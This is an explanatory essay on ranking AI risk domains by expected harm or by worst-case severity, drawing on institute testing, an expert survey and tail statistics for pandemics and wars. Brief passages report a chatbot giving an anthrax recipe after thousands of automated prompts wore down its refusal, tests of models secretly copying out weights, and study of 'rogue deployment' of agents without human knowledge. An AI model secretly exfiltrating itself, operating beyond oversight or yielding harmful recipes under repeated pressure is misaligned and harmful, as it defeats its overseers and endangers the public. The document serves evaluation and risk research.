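# Expected harm and worst-case severity as ways of ranking AI risk domains

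## What evaluators rank, and two ways to rank it

An AI risk domain is a class of harm from artificial intelligence that people test for as a unit, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or fraud. The evaluators who do this testing may work for the company that develops an AI system, a government institute or an outside group. They cannot test every system for every harm, so they rank the domains and start near the top. They can rank by expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, or by worst-case severity, which depends only on how bad the worst plausible outcome would be. The two criteria can produce quite different rankings of the same domains, even when the facts about each domain are the same.

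### Risk domains and the people who test them

There is no standard list of risk domains. *Our Research Agenda*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, lists six: cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific ability with both beneficial and harmful uses), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) covers areas including cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 domains, including discrimination and loss of privacy.

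Evaluators treat a domain as a unit mostly because each one needs its own tests and specialists. For cyber misuse, the AI Security Institute has built more than 80 automated tests, the hardest of which require roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert. It also has experts question models by hand to find the limits of their ability. For autonomous systems, it built 50 tasks on self-replication, one of which measures whether a model can secretly copy out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, while finishing a legitimate job. For weapons, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused until they sent it thousands of automated prompts, and then it gave them a recipe. That kind of testing reveals almost nothing about whether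 the same chatbot can break into a company's network.

The institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, making it one of the largest bodies of its kind. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes. Some outside groups specialise. METR, a donor-supported organisation, spent much of the spring on a single question within loss of control, according to its *Progress Report* (2026): whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment". This term means a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

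### Why evaluators have to rank

Time is the tightest limit for evaluators outside the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they still tend to get days rather than weeks with a new model. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, and the British institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Evaluators also can't make up for the short time by running more tests at once. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on requests, and they hit the cap quickly.

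Money is another constraint. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. To do that responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Staff are scarce too. Apart from senior leaders, employees of the British institute earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there.

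Evaluators rank risks even when they don't write the ranking down. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) complain that current methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks come first. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, one developer scored 75% for prioritising the most severe and probable harms but 0% for having a defined method of modelling risk. The reviewers also wanted more detail on the likelihood and severity scores behind the developer's priorities. Without those scores, an outsider cannot tell why one harm ranks above another, or whether better evidence would change the order.

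The British institute explains its reasons more openly. It looks for risks that could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and that a government body is well placed to address. These criteria start with severity and don't include probability, though the institute says its choice of domains may change as it learns about the "severity and prevalence" of emerging risks.

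### The two criteria defined

Expected harm is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its size. If a domain has n possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and harms h₁ to hₙ, then

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Suppose that in a given year a domain has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 50 deaths and a 1 in 100 chance of causing 1,000, and otherwise causes none. Its expected harm is (0.1 × 50) + (0.01 × 1,000) = 15 deaths a year. This is an average over the possible outcomes, none of which is 15 deaths.

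Safety engineers also define risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, trace this definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. Mature industries apply it by setting numerical limits on the probability of a specific harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

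Worst-case severity is the size of the worst outcome judged plausible. Judging whether an outcome is plausible requires a rough estimate of its likelihood, but its exact probability doesn't affect the ranking after that. Two equally large disasters, both judged plausible, rank equally even if one has a 1 in 50 chance and the other a 1 in 50,000 chance.

Developers' own policies are closer to this second way than aviation or nuclear rules are. Most of them depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible. They often leave out facts needed to estimate how likely it is, such as who would want to attack and what obstacles they would face.

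### A three-domain example

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. An evaluator has three domains to rank, and each has a single harmful outcome that either happens in a given year or does not.

| Domain | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Rank by expected harm | Rank by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
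| A: bad health advice from chatbots | Certain | 500 | 500 | 1 | 3 |
| B: cyberattack on hospitals and power | 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| C: AI-assisted pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 20 million | 200 | 2 | 1 |

Each domain has one harmful outcome, so the sum in the formula has one term, probability times deaths. Domain A gives 1 × 500 = 500 expected deaths, B gives 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, and C gives 20,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 200. Ranking by expected harm gives the order A, C, B. Ranking by worst case uses only the number of deaths and gives C, B, A, which moves bad health advice (A) from first to last.

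In the table, all the deaths are ones that would not have happened without AI, and the evaluator measures them against the same baseline in every domain. Baselines vary in real assessments. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compared their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The table also rests on the assumption that a week of testing would prevent the same share of deaths in every domain. If testing could halve the deaths in B but prevent almost none in A, the evaluator would have good reason to start with B despite its smaller total.

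Rankings also depend on how the evaluator divides risks into domains, and this affects expected harm more than worst-case severity. Suppose the evaluator splits A into ten narrower domains (wrong doses, missed diagnoses and so on) with 50 deaths each. Each now ranks below B and C on expected harm, although the underlying risks haven't changed, because A's expected harm is split among them. Dividing C into a dozen kinds of pandemic would not change its worst case, provided one of them could still kill 20 million people.

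### How far the order depends on one probability

The expected-harm order is most vulnerable to error in the estimated probability of C, the pandemic, which the example sets at 1 in 100,000. C overtakes A and ranks first when its probability times 20 million exceeds 500. This happens above 1 in 40,000, which is two and a half times the example's estimate. C falls below B, into last place, when its probability is under 1 in 200,000.

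Nobody can measure differences of this size. Even if AI and biology never changed, it would take about 120,000 years without an AI-assisted pandemic to rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly chance as high as 1 in 40,000. Engineers get around the same difficulty in power networks by splitting the system into parts, measuring how often each part fails and combining the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this method is mostly unavailable for modern AI systems, because they can't be split into components with known failure rates and can fail in ways nobody had listed.

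For novel or rare events, they recommend broad probability bands, typically a factor of ten wide, instead of exact probabilities. That is sensible, but it does not settle the ranking. If C's annual probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, its expected deaths are between 200 and 2,000 a year. A's 500 falls inside that range, so an evaluator who has placed C in the correct band still does not know whether it ranks above A.

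### The case for each criterion

One argument for ranking by expected harm is that it gives every death the same weight, since someone who dies after following a chatbot's advice has lost as much as someone who dies in a pandemic. In the example, ranking by worst case puts 500 certain deaths a year last because they never happen together in one large disaster. Another argument is that expected harm uses all the evidence an evaluator has, about probability as well as size. Suppose a new safeguard cut the chance of C from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion. Expected deaths would fall from 200 a year to one every 500 years, and C would drop to the bottom of the list. In the worst-case ranking, C would stay at the top for as long as anyone still called it plausible, so the evaluator would keep spending the scarce week on a problem that somebody else had almost solved.

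However, worst-case severity does not depend on probability, the number we know least. The chance of C could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction without changing the order C, B, A. In this example, the order also tolerates large errors in severity, since C's toll is 10,000 times B's and would have to be overestimated by that much before C lost first place. The expected-harm order is more fragile, because C would overtake A if its chance were more than 2.5 times the estimate. This fragility is hard to see in the table. A's 500 deaths could come from counting cases, while C's 200 come from multiplying one guess by another, yet both look equally reliable in the same column. Ziosi and colleagues warn that single scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when they are used to compare domains and allocate resources, which are the purposes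 of a ranking.

Neither argument refutes the other, and how much each should count depends on facts that the example leaves out, such as whether a domain's harm has a heavy tail, meaning that very large disasters are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. An evaluator therefore starts by describing each domain's harm as a range of outcomes, checks whether rare disasters dominate the total, estimates the toll of a pandemic and settles on a worst case. The evaluator then decides, as matters of principle, what to do when the probabilities cannot be trusted and how much extinction counts beyond its death toll. After checking for known errors (inflated threats, judgments swayed by dread, and likelier harms that go untested), the evaluator chooses a rule that combines severity and probability in one ranking.

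## Describing a domain's harm as a range of outcomes

The three-domain example gave each domain a single harmful outcome, with one probability and one death toll, but real domains have many possible outcomes. A cyberattack on hospitals might delay a few operations, or it might close emergency departments across a country for weeks. An evaluator who records one likelihood and one impact has to choose one outcome to represent them all, and that choice affects both expected harm and worst-case severity.

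Suppose domain B, the cyberattack on hospitals and power, has three possible outcomes instead of one, and at most one of them happens in any year:

| Outcome in domain B | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outage | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| National outage | 4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Long collapse of the power grid | 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 |

B still has 100 expected deaths a year, so its expected-harm ranking doesn't change, but its worst case has grown from 2,000 deaths to 50,000. An evaluator who recorded only the most likely outcome, the local outage, would miss 90% of the expected harm and put the worst case at 50 deaths.

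### How experts spread probability over levels of harm

AI has caused too few disasters for anyone to fill in such a table from records, so researchers ask experts for the numbers, a process called elicitation. Some ask about small parts of a risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models with tens of inputs, such as the size of the ransom in a cyberattack. For each input, at each of five levels of AI capability, experts give a best guess and a confidence interval. They do this in two rounds, spread over a long period to avoid fatigue. The confidence interval shows how unsure an expert is about one number, not the range of outcomes a domain could produce. For example, an expert could be very sure that a domain has a 1% chance of killing a million people and a 99% chance of killing nobody.

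*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the survey of 272 experts that MIT summarised for the public, asked directly for the range of outcomes. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity protects them from pressure to agree with famous colleagues, and the written reasons help clear up disagreements caused by misreading the question. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three.

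The experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between late 2025 and late 2030. An expert who thought a risk would probably do moderate damage but might do far more could put 70 points on level 3 and 10 on level 5.

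| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

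The full scale has eight more columns, for harms such as damage to infrastructure, loss of privacy and the erosion of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $200 billion would therefore count as catastrophic.

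Experts divided their points once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### What the experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues turned each risk's points into a mean severity, from 1 to 5, and also reported the average share of points on level 5, which is the chance of catastrophe. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

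| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, cyber offence and weapons design. The term covers harm from misuse, accidents and AI systems with their own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means the race between developers or states that pushes them to release unsafe systems.

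Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, every risk stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (all 12%), inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation (both 11%).

Mitigations cut mean severity by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, depending on the risk. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks where it started high. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a high number may simply have more room to fall. The survey results don't show which is right. The survey's wording also left "pragmatic" deliberately vague, so one expert may have pictured a few company policies and another a new regulator.

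The 18 risks overlap heavily, so their probabilities don't combine into one figure. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and the same disaster would count twice. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against adding the figures up because of this overlap.

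### What happens when you average levels

Saeri and colleagues calculate mean severity by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% on levels 1 to 5 scores 2.55. The calculation looks like the formula for expected harm, but it uses the level numbers in place of the size of the harm. These numbers form an ordinal scale, meaning they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them. Averaging treats every step as equal, so moving from level 1 to level 2 (worse injuries) counts as much as moving from level 4 to level 5 (more than a million deaths).

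Two more hypothetical domains, D and E, both have a mean severity of 3.5. Domain D has a 50% chance of level 3 and a 50% chance of level 4, while Domain E has a 50% chance of level 2 and a 50% chance of level 5. Only E can kill millions of people. Their expected financial losses also differ greatly. If a typical loss is $100,000 at level 2, $10 million at level 3, $1 billion at level 4 and $1 trillion at level 5, the expected loss is about $505 million in D and roughly a thousand times as much in E, about $500 billion.

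MIT FutureTech's chart plots mean severity against the combined probability of levels 3, 4 and 5. The combined probability doesn't help here because it gives one death the same weight as a million. D would score 100% and E 50%, so a reader looking for the worst risks in the top right corner of the chart would pick D.

The same pattern appears in the real data, but it is weaker. The top five risks differ by only 0.05 in mean severity, while their chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. False information has a much smaller chance of catastrophe than dangerous capabilities, but its mean severity is nearly as high because experts rated its lesser outcomes as slightly worse. Without the points on level 5, false information averages 3.21 and dangerous capabilities 3.08.

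The chance of catastrophe is the better of the two guides to expected harm. If a risk has a 10% chance of catastrophe (level 5) and all its harm is financial, level 5 would add at least $10 billion to the expected loss, because a catastrophe costs at least $100 billion. The other four levels together could add at most $9 billion, which is 90% of level 4's upper limit. So level 5 would account for most of the expected loss from each of the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

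Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe. Mean severity has the advantage of being less sensitive to that disagreement because it averages severity levels. It is a reasonable summary of how bad a risk will typically be, but evaluators need a different measure to compare expected harm.

### Two rankings of the same risks

Sorting by chance of catastrophe changes the order. Environmental harm is outside the top five on mean severity but has a 17% chance of catastrophe, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article in the trade press. Misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, is also outside the top five and also has a chance of about 17%. Eight of the risks compare as follows:

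| Risk | Place by mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Place among these eight by chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st | 21.5% | 1st |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Joint 1st | 21.0% | 2nd |
| Power centralisation | 4th | 18.0% | 3rd |
| Environmental harm | Below 5th | 17% | About 4th |
| Misalignment | Below 5th | About 17% | About 4th |
| Competitive dynamics | Joint 1st | 16.6% | About 4th |
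| Governance failure | Below 5th | 14% | 7th |
| False information | 5th | 12.8% | 8th |

When risks are ranked by their chance of catastrophe, false information falls the furthest of the top five, from fifth place to eighth or lower. Competitive dynamics drops from a tie for first to a near-tie with environmental harm and misalignment. The dangerous capabilities domain and the weapons and cyberattacks domain lead on both measures, so an evaluator can put them first without deciding which measure is better.

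The project uses both orders. The paper ranks the five most severe risks by mean severity, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive web page, sorts by the catastrophic level by default.

Sampling error makes the order in the middle of either list uncertain. Treating the experts on each risk as separate random samples gives the 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 15 points, so that gap is probably real. The 4.9-point gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics could easily be due to chance.

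### How far to trust the numbers

The experts were not a random sample. Some put themselves forward through a public form, and only 163 of the 826 people invited by email or through colleagues completed the survey. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend hours answering questions about it. Saeri and colleagues accept this, and add that experts may be especially worried about their own fields, which are the only ones they rated. They also cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of prediction. They still chose specialists, arguing that generalists don't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart.

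A different group of experts rated each risk, so the ranking could change if some groups exaggerate more than others. If every expert exaggerated by the same amount, the order would stay the same. The 17% for environmental harm comes from 34 people and the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks from 84. If environmental specialists are more or less pessimistic by temperament than the other group, the difference between the two figures partly reflects that temperament.

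An average can also hide a split within a group. If half the experts gave a risk a 40% chance of catastrophe and half gave it 3%, the average would be 21.5%, which none of them believed. Some of the survey's disagreements were like this. On misalignment, some experts thought current AI systems could not have goals of their own, while others thought the harm was unlikely but potentially very fast and catastrophic.

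A bigger problem is that the scale counts a $100 billion loss as "catastrophic", the same as a million deaths, which works out at $100,000 a death. Experts who rated fraud and cyberattacks wrote that losses involving AI already exceeded $20 billion a year, enough to reach $100 billion in five years. On that reading, a catastrophe is almost certain even if nobody dies. Most of the group can't have read the scale this way, or the average for weapons and cyberattacks would be far above 21%. Another expert pointed out that it would also be a catastrophe if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, even in a future where AI made society better off overall. So it would be a mistake to read any of these figures as the chance of a million deaths.

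Saeri and colleagues knew about much of this. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, and one expert asked where to put them. They also concede that permanent authoritarian rule, another catastrophic outcome on their scale, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They reply that any scale covering 24 very different risks will be imprecise, that they tested theirs on six people beforehand, and that fixing it properly would take a separate Delphi study. They also note that the scale has no column for harm to AI systems, so they left the AI welfare risk out of their main charts.

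Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest of these is about a sixtieth of the survey's figure for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues reply that the tournaments set a much higher bar for a catastrophe, which in one tournament was 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the survey. That could explain all or only part of the gap, depending on how quickly the chance of a disaster falls as its size grows. They also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, citing a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak support, because a thousand deaths is a far lower bar than a million and a factor of ten is a wide margin. If the survey's figures were ten times too high, dangerous capabilities would have a 2%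 chance of catastrophe and none of the 24 risks would reach 10%.

The same uncertainty affects the paper's comparison with safety standards in other fields. Saeri and colleagues argue that many safety frameworks, including those for American dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that nuclear power and aviation would too. Even a 2% chance would be far too high by those industries' standards, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were much too high. But the comparison doesn't help to rank the risks. The researchers call 10% a reference level for describing the results, and small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below it.

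### Severity and concern

The survey also asked all the experts to pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6%). Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five for severity but not for concern. Overreliance on AI came eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity.

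Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts may have picked risks outside their own fields because those risks were prominent, or they may have cared about things the severity scale leaves out. The written comments favour the second explanation, at least in part. One expert worried about overreliance because it grows unnoticed and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. Another chose the loss of human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected", and a third chose three risks that were already causing harm. Reversibility, neglect and urgency are sensible reasons to prioritise a risk, but they are different from severity. An evaluator who used the list of concerns as a severity ranking would be including these other factors without knowing how much each one counted.

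### What the survey cannot rank

Evaluators cannot test for some of the 24 risks. Competitive dynamics, for example, is a race between organisations that makes other harms more likely, so no one can find it by questioning a model. Other categories are too broad. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers both domain B and domain C of the three-domain example, so its 21% does not help an evaluator decide whether to test first for cyberattacks or for biological weapons. Saeri and colleagues considered narrower categories but judged that answering three rounds of questions about them would be too much work for the experts.

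The survey also doesn't produce a ranking by worst-case severity. Experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations. If a 5% chance is enough to make an outcome plausible, all 24 risks have the same worst case, level 5. Ranking them would require dividing level 5, which ranges from a million deaths to human extinction, and from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion in losses. Two risks with the same 20% chance of catastrophe could differ a hundredfold in expected loss, depending on where in level 5 their catastrophes fell.

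## Checking whether rare disasters dominate expected harm

Ranking by expected harm should give much the same list as ranking by worst case for some heavy-tailed risks, but not for all of them. Some people who put catastrophes first argue that the choice of criterion makes little difference, because pandemics and wars have heavy tails and the few worst events therefore account for most of the expected deaths.

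### The tail index

The usual model of a heavy tail is a power law:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

X is the death toll of an event, m is the smallest toll that counts as an event, and a is the tail index, which sets how fast the chance of an event falls as its death toll rises. A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1, an event is a tenth as likely to kill more than 10,000 people as to kill more than 1,000. With an index of 0.5 it is about a third as likely, and with an index of 1.6 it is about a fortieth as likely.

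Dividing death tolls into tenfold bands (1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000 and so on) shows which events contribute most to expected deaths. Moving up one band multiplies the deaths by 10 and the probability by 10^−a, so it multiplies the band's contribution by 10^(1−a). If a is 1, every band contributes the same amount. If a is below 1, each band contributes more than the one before. In both cases, the mean is infinite if death tolls have no upper limit. If a is above 1, the contributions shrink and the mean is finite. A real disaster can't kill more people than are alive, so its mean death toll is finite for any value of a.

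Suppose the smallest event kills 1,000 people and no event can kill more than 8 billion. With a cap H, the share of expected deaths that comes from events above some toll t is

(H^(1−a) − t^(1−a)) / (H^(1−a) − m^(1−a))

For an index of 0.5, these powers are square roots. With t at a million, the share is (89,443 − 1,000) / (89,443 − 32), or about 99%.

| Tail index | Chance that an event kills over a million | Average deaths per event | Share of expected deaths from events above a million |
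|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 2.8 million | 99% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 8,800 | 37% |
| 1.6 | 1 in 63,000 | 2,700 | 1.6% |

All three distributions have heavy tails, but an evaluator who ignored every event above a million deaths would miss nearly all the expected harm in the first and almost none in the third. The evaluator therefore needs to know a domain's tail index, not just that its tail is heavy.

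The cap also matters much more when the index is low. Cutting it from 8 billion to 80 million reduces the average toll in the first row tenfold, to about 280,000, and leaves the third row almost unchanged. For a domain with an index well below 1, expected harm depends heavily on the evaluator's judgment of the largest possible disaster, which ranking by worst-case severity also requires.

### When the two criteria agree

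A low index doesn't guarantee agreement, because the power law describes how large events are but not how often they happen. Expected deaths per year are the average toll per event multiplied by the number of events per year.

Two more invented domains, F and G, both have an index of 0.5 and a smallest event of 1,000 deaths. An event in F can kill up to 8 billion people, and one happens every hundred years on average. An event in G can kill up to 80 million, and one happens every five years on average. Expected deaths are about 28,000 a year in F and about 57,000 in G. F therefore ranks first by worst case and G by expected harm, although rare disasters dominate the expected harm in both.

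If two domains share an index below 1 and one has a cap R times higher, its average toll is about R^(1−a) times higher. The two criteria agree unless events in the higher-cap domain are rarer by more than that factor. F's cap is 100 times G's, which makes its average toll 10 times higher, but its events are 20 times rarer, so G has the higher expected harm. As the index approaches 1, the factor shrinks towards 1 and even a small difference in frequency can reverse the order. If both domains could kill everyone, they tie on worst case and only expected harm can separate them.

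### Estimates for pandemics, wars and terrorism

Researchers report the weight of a tail in three forms. Some give the tail index, and others give the exponent of the probability density, the curve that shows how likely tolls around a given size are. This exponent is always one larger than the tail index. Specialists in extreme events often give a shape parameter equal to 1/a, where a is the tail index, so a higher number means a heavier tail. Confusing these forms can reverse a conclusion, for example if a reader mistakes a density exponent of 1.6 for the tail index, which is actually 0.6.

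Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. For wars between states, Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used 95 conflicts from 1823 to 2003. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Their results convert as follows:

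| Events | Measure of size | Published figure | Tail index | Events behind the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics since 429 BC | Total deaths | Shape parameter 1.62 | 0.62 | About 25 of 72 |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 | Deaths per year as a share of world population | Tail exponent −0.71 | 0.71 | 151 of 395 |
| Interstate wars | Battle deaths | Density exponent 1.53 | 0.53 | 51 of 95 |
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | Density exponent 2.4 | 1.4 | Attacks with at least 10 deaths |

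On these figures, rare disasters dominate expected deaths from pandemics and interstate wars, but not from terrorism. With an index of 1.4, attacks at least as deadly as those of September 11, 2001 would account for only about 10% of the expected deaths from attacks that kill ten or more people.

**Pandemics.** The pattern is visible in Cirillo and Taleb's list before anyone fits a curve to it. The 18 epidemics with at least a million deaths account for about 98% of all the deaths, and the Black Death alone accounts for 39%. (The list dates from April 2020, so it counts only 133,500 deaths from COVID-19.)

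Because a death toll cannot exceed the world's population, Cirillo and Taleb rescaled the tolls so that this maximum became infinite, while tolls in the historical range barely changed. They fitted a power law to the rescaled tolls and then converted the result back to actual deaths. This gave an average toll of 20.1 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the records. The recorded average is lower because the list is too short to include the largest epidemics that the model allows.

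The estimate is much less certain than it looks in the table. Its standard error gives the tail index a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, which covers all three rows of the worked example. Cirillo and Taleb tested the estimate by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20%, and by dropping up to seven epidemics at a time, and it hardly changed. Those tests address errors in the records but don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 25 large epidemics.

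*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fitted them just as well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, so the tail is heavy but the mean is finite even without a cap. The power law held up only for the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths. The index also kept rising as Corral raised the threshold for inclusion, whereas a true power law would give roughly the same index at every threshold.

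The dispute affects a ranking less than one might expect. If you cap Corral's log-normal fit at 8 billion deaths, epidemics that kill more than a million people still account for about 99% of the expected deaths. Whether the mean would be infinite with an unlimited population is a separate question.

Marani and colleagues' 0.71 does not replicate Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, because it is based on a different measure, deaths per year relative to world population. They also left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, and every epidemic after 1945. Their results still show how much frequency matters. They found that one distribution of sizes fitted the whole period, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. As a result, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza varied sevenfold, from 0.27% to 1.9%, even though the tail did not change.

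**Wars.** The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, about 2,000 times as many as the median interstate war. Under Clauset's model, the chance of at least one war that large in any century is 43%. Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers 565 conflicts over two thousand years and also finds a tail so heavy that the mean looks infinite.

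In *How bad could a war get*, Clare and Martin reviewed six papers and a book and found density exponents from 1.35 to 1.74, which are tail indexes of 0.35 to 0.74. Only two of the papers had tested distributions other than a power law, and both found alternatives that also fitted the data. One of the two, González-Val's *War size distribution* (2015), could not rule out a log-normal.

When statistics can't determine the shape of a tail, it helps to know how events grow. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tracked deaths from year to year within wars. Overall, annual deaths were about as likely to rise by a factor of 10 or even 100 the next year as to fall by the same factor. But very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, while interstate wars remained at risk of escalating. The researchers could use this difference to reproduce the different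 sizes of the two kinds of war. The evidence on interstate wars is limited to 97 year-to-year changes, compared with 1,415 for civil wars.

An evaluator can also check whether each stage of harm in an AI domain can feed the next, as it can when a pathogen or self-copying program multiplies. A chatbot gives bad health advice to one user at a time, though a flaw in a popular model could mislead many users at once.

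Clauset and Woodard removed the September 11 attacks from data on terrorist attacks, fitted several curves to the rest and calculated how likely an attack of that size had been. They estimated a probability of 11–35% over the forty years, so the attacks were not extremely unlikely. The range is wide partly because the estimate depends on the choice of curve. In an *Editorial* on the paper, Paddock (2013) noted that discussants had questioned how best to model rare events and whether attacks are independent of one another, as the method assumes.

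### Grilo's reanalyses

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has used power laws to argue against concentrating on the largest disasters. In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Grilo treats the average of 1.60 from Clare and Martin's review as the tail index of war deaths, and concludes that spending to save lives in wars 1,000 times as deadly should be 0.00158% as large.

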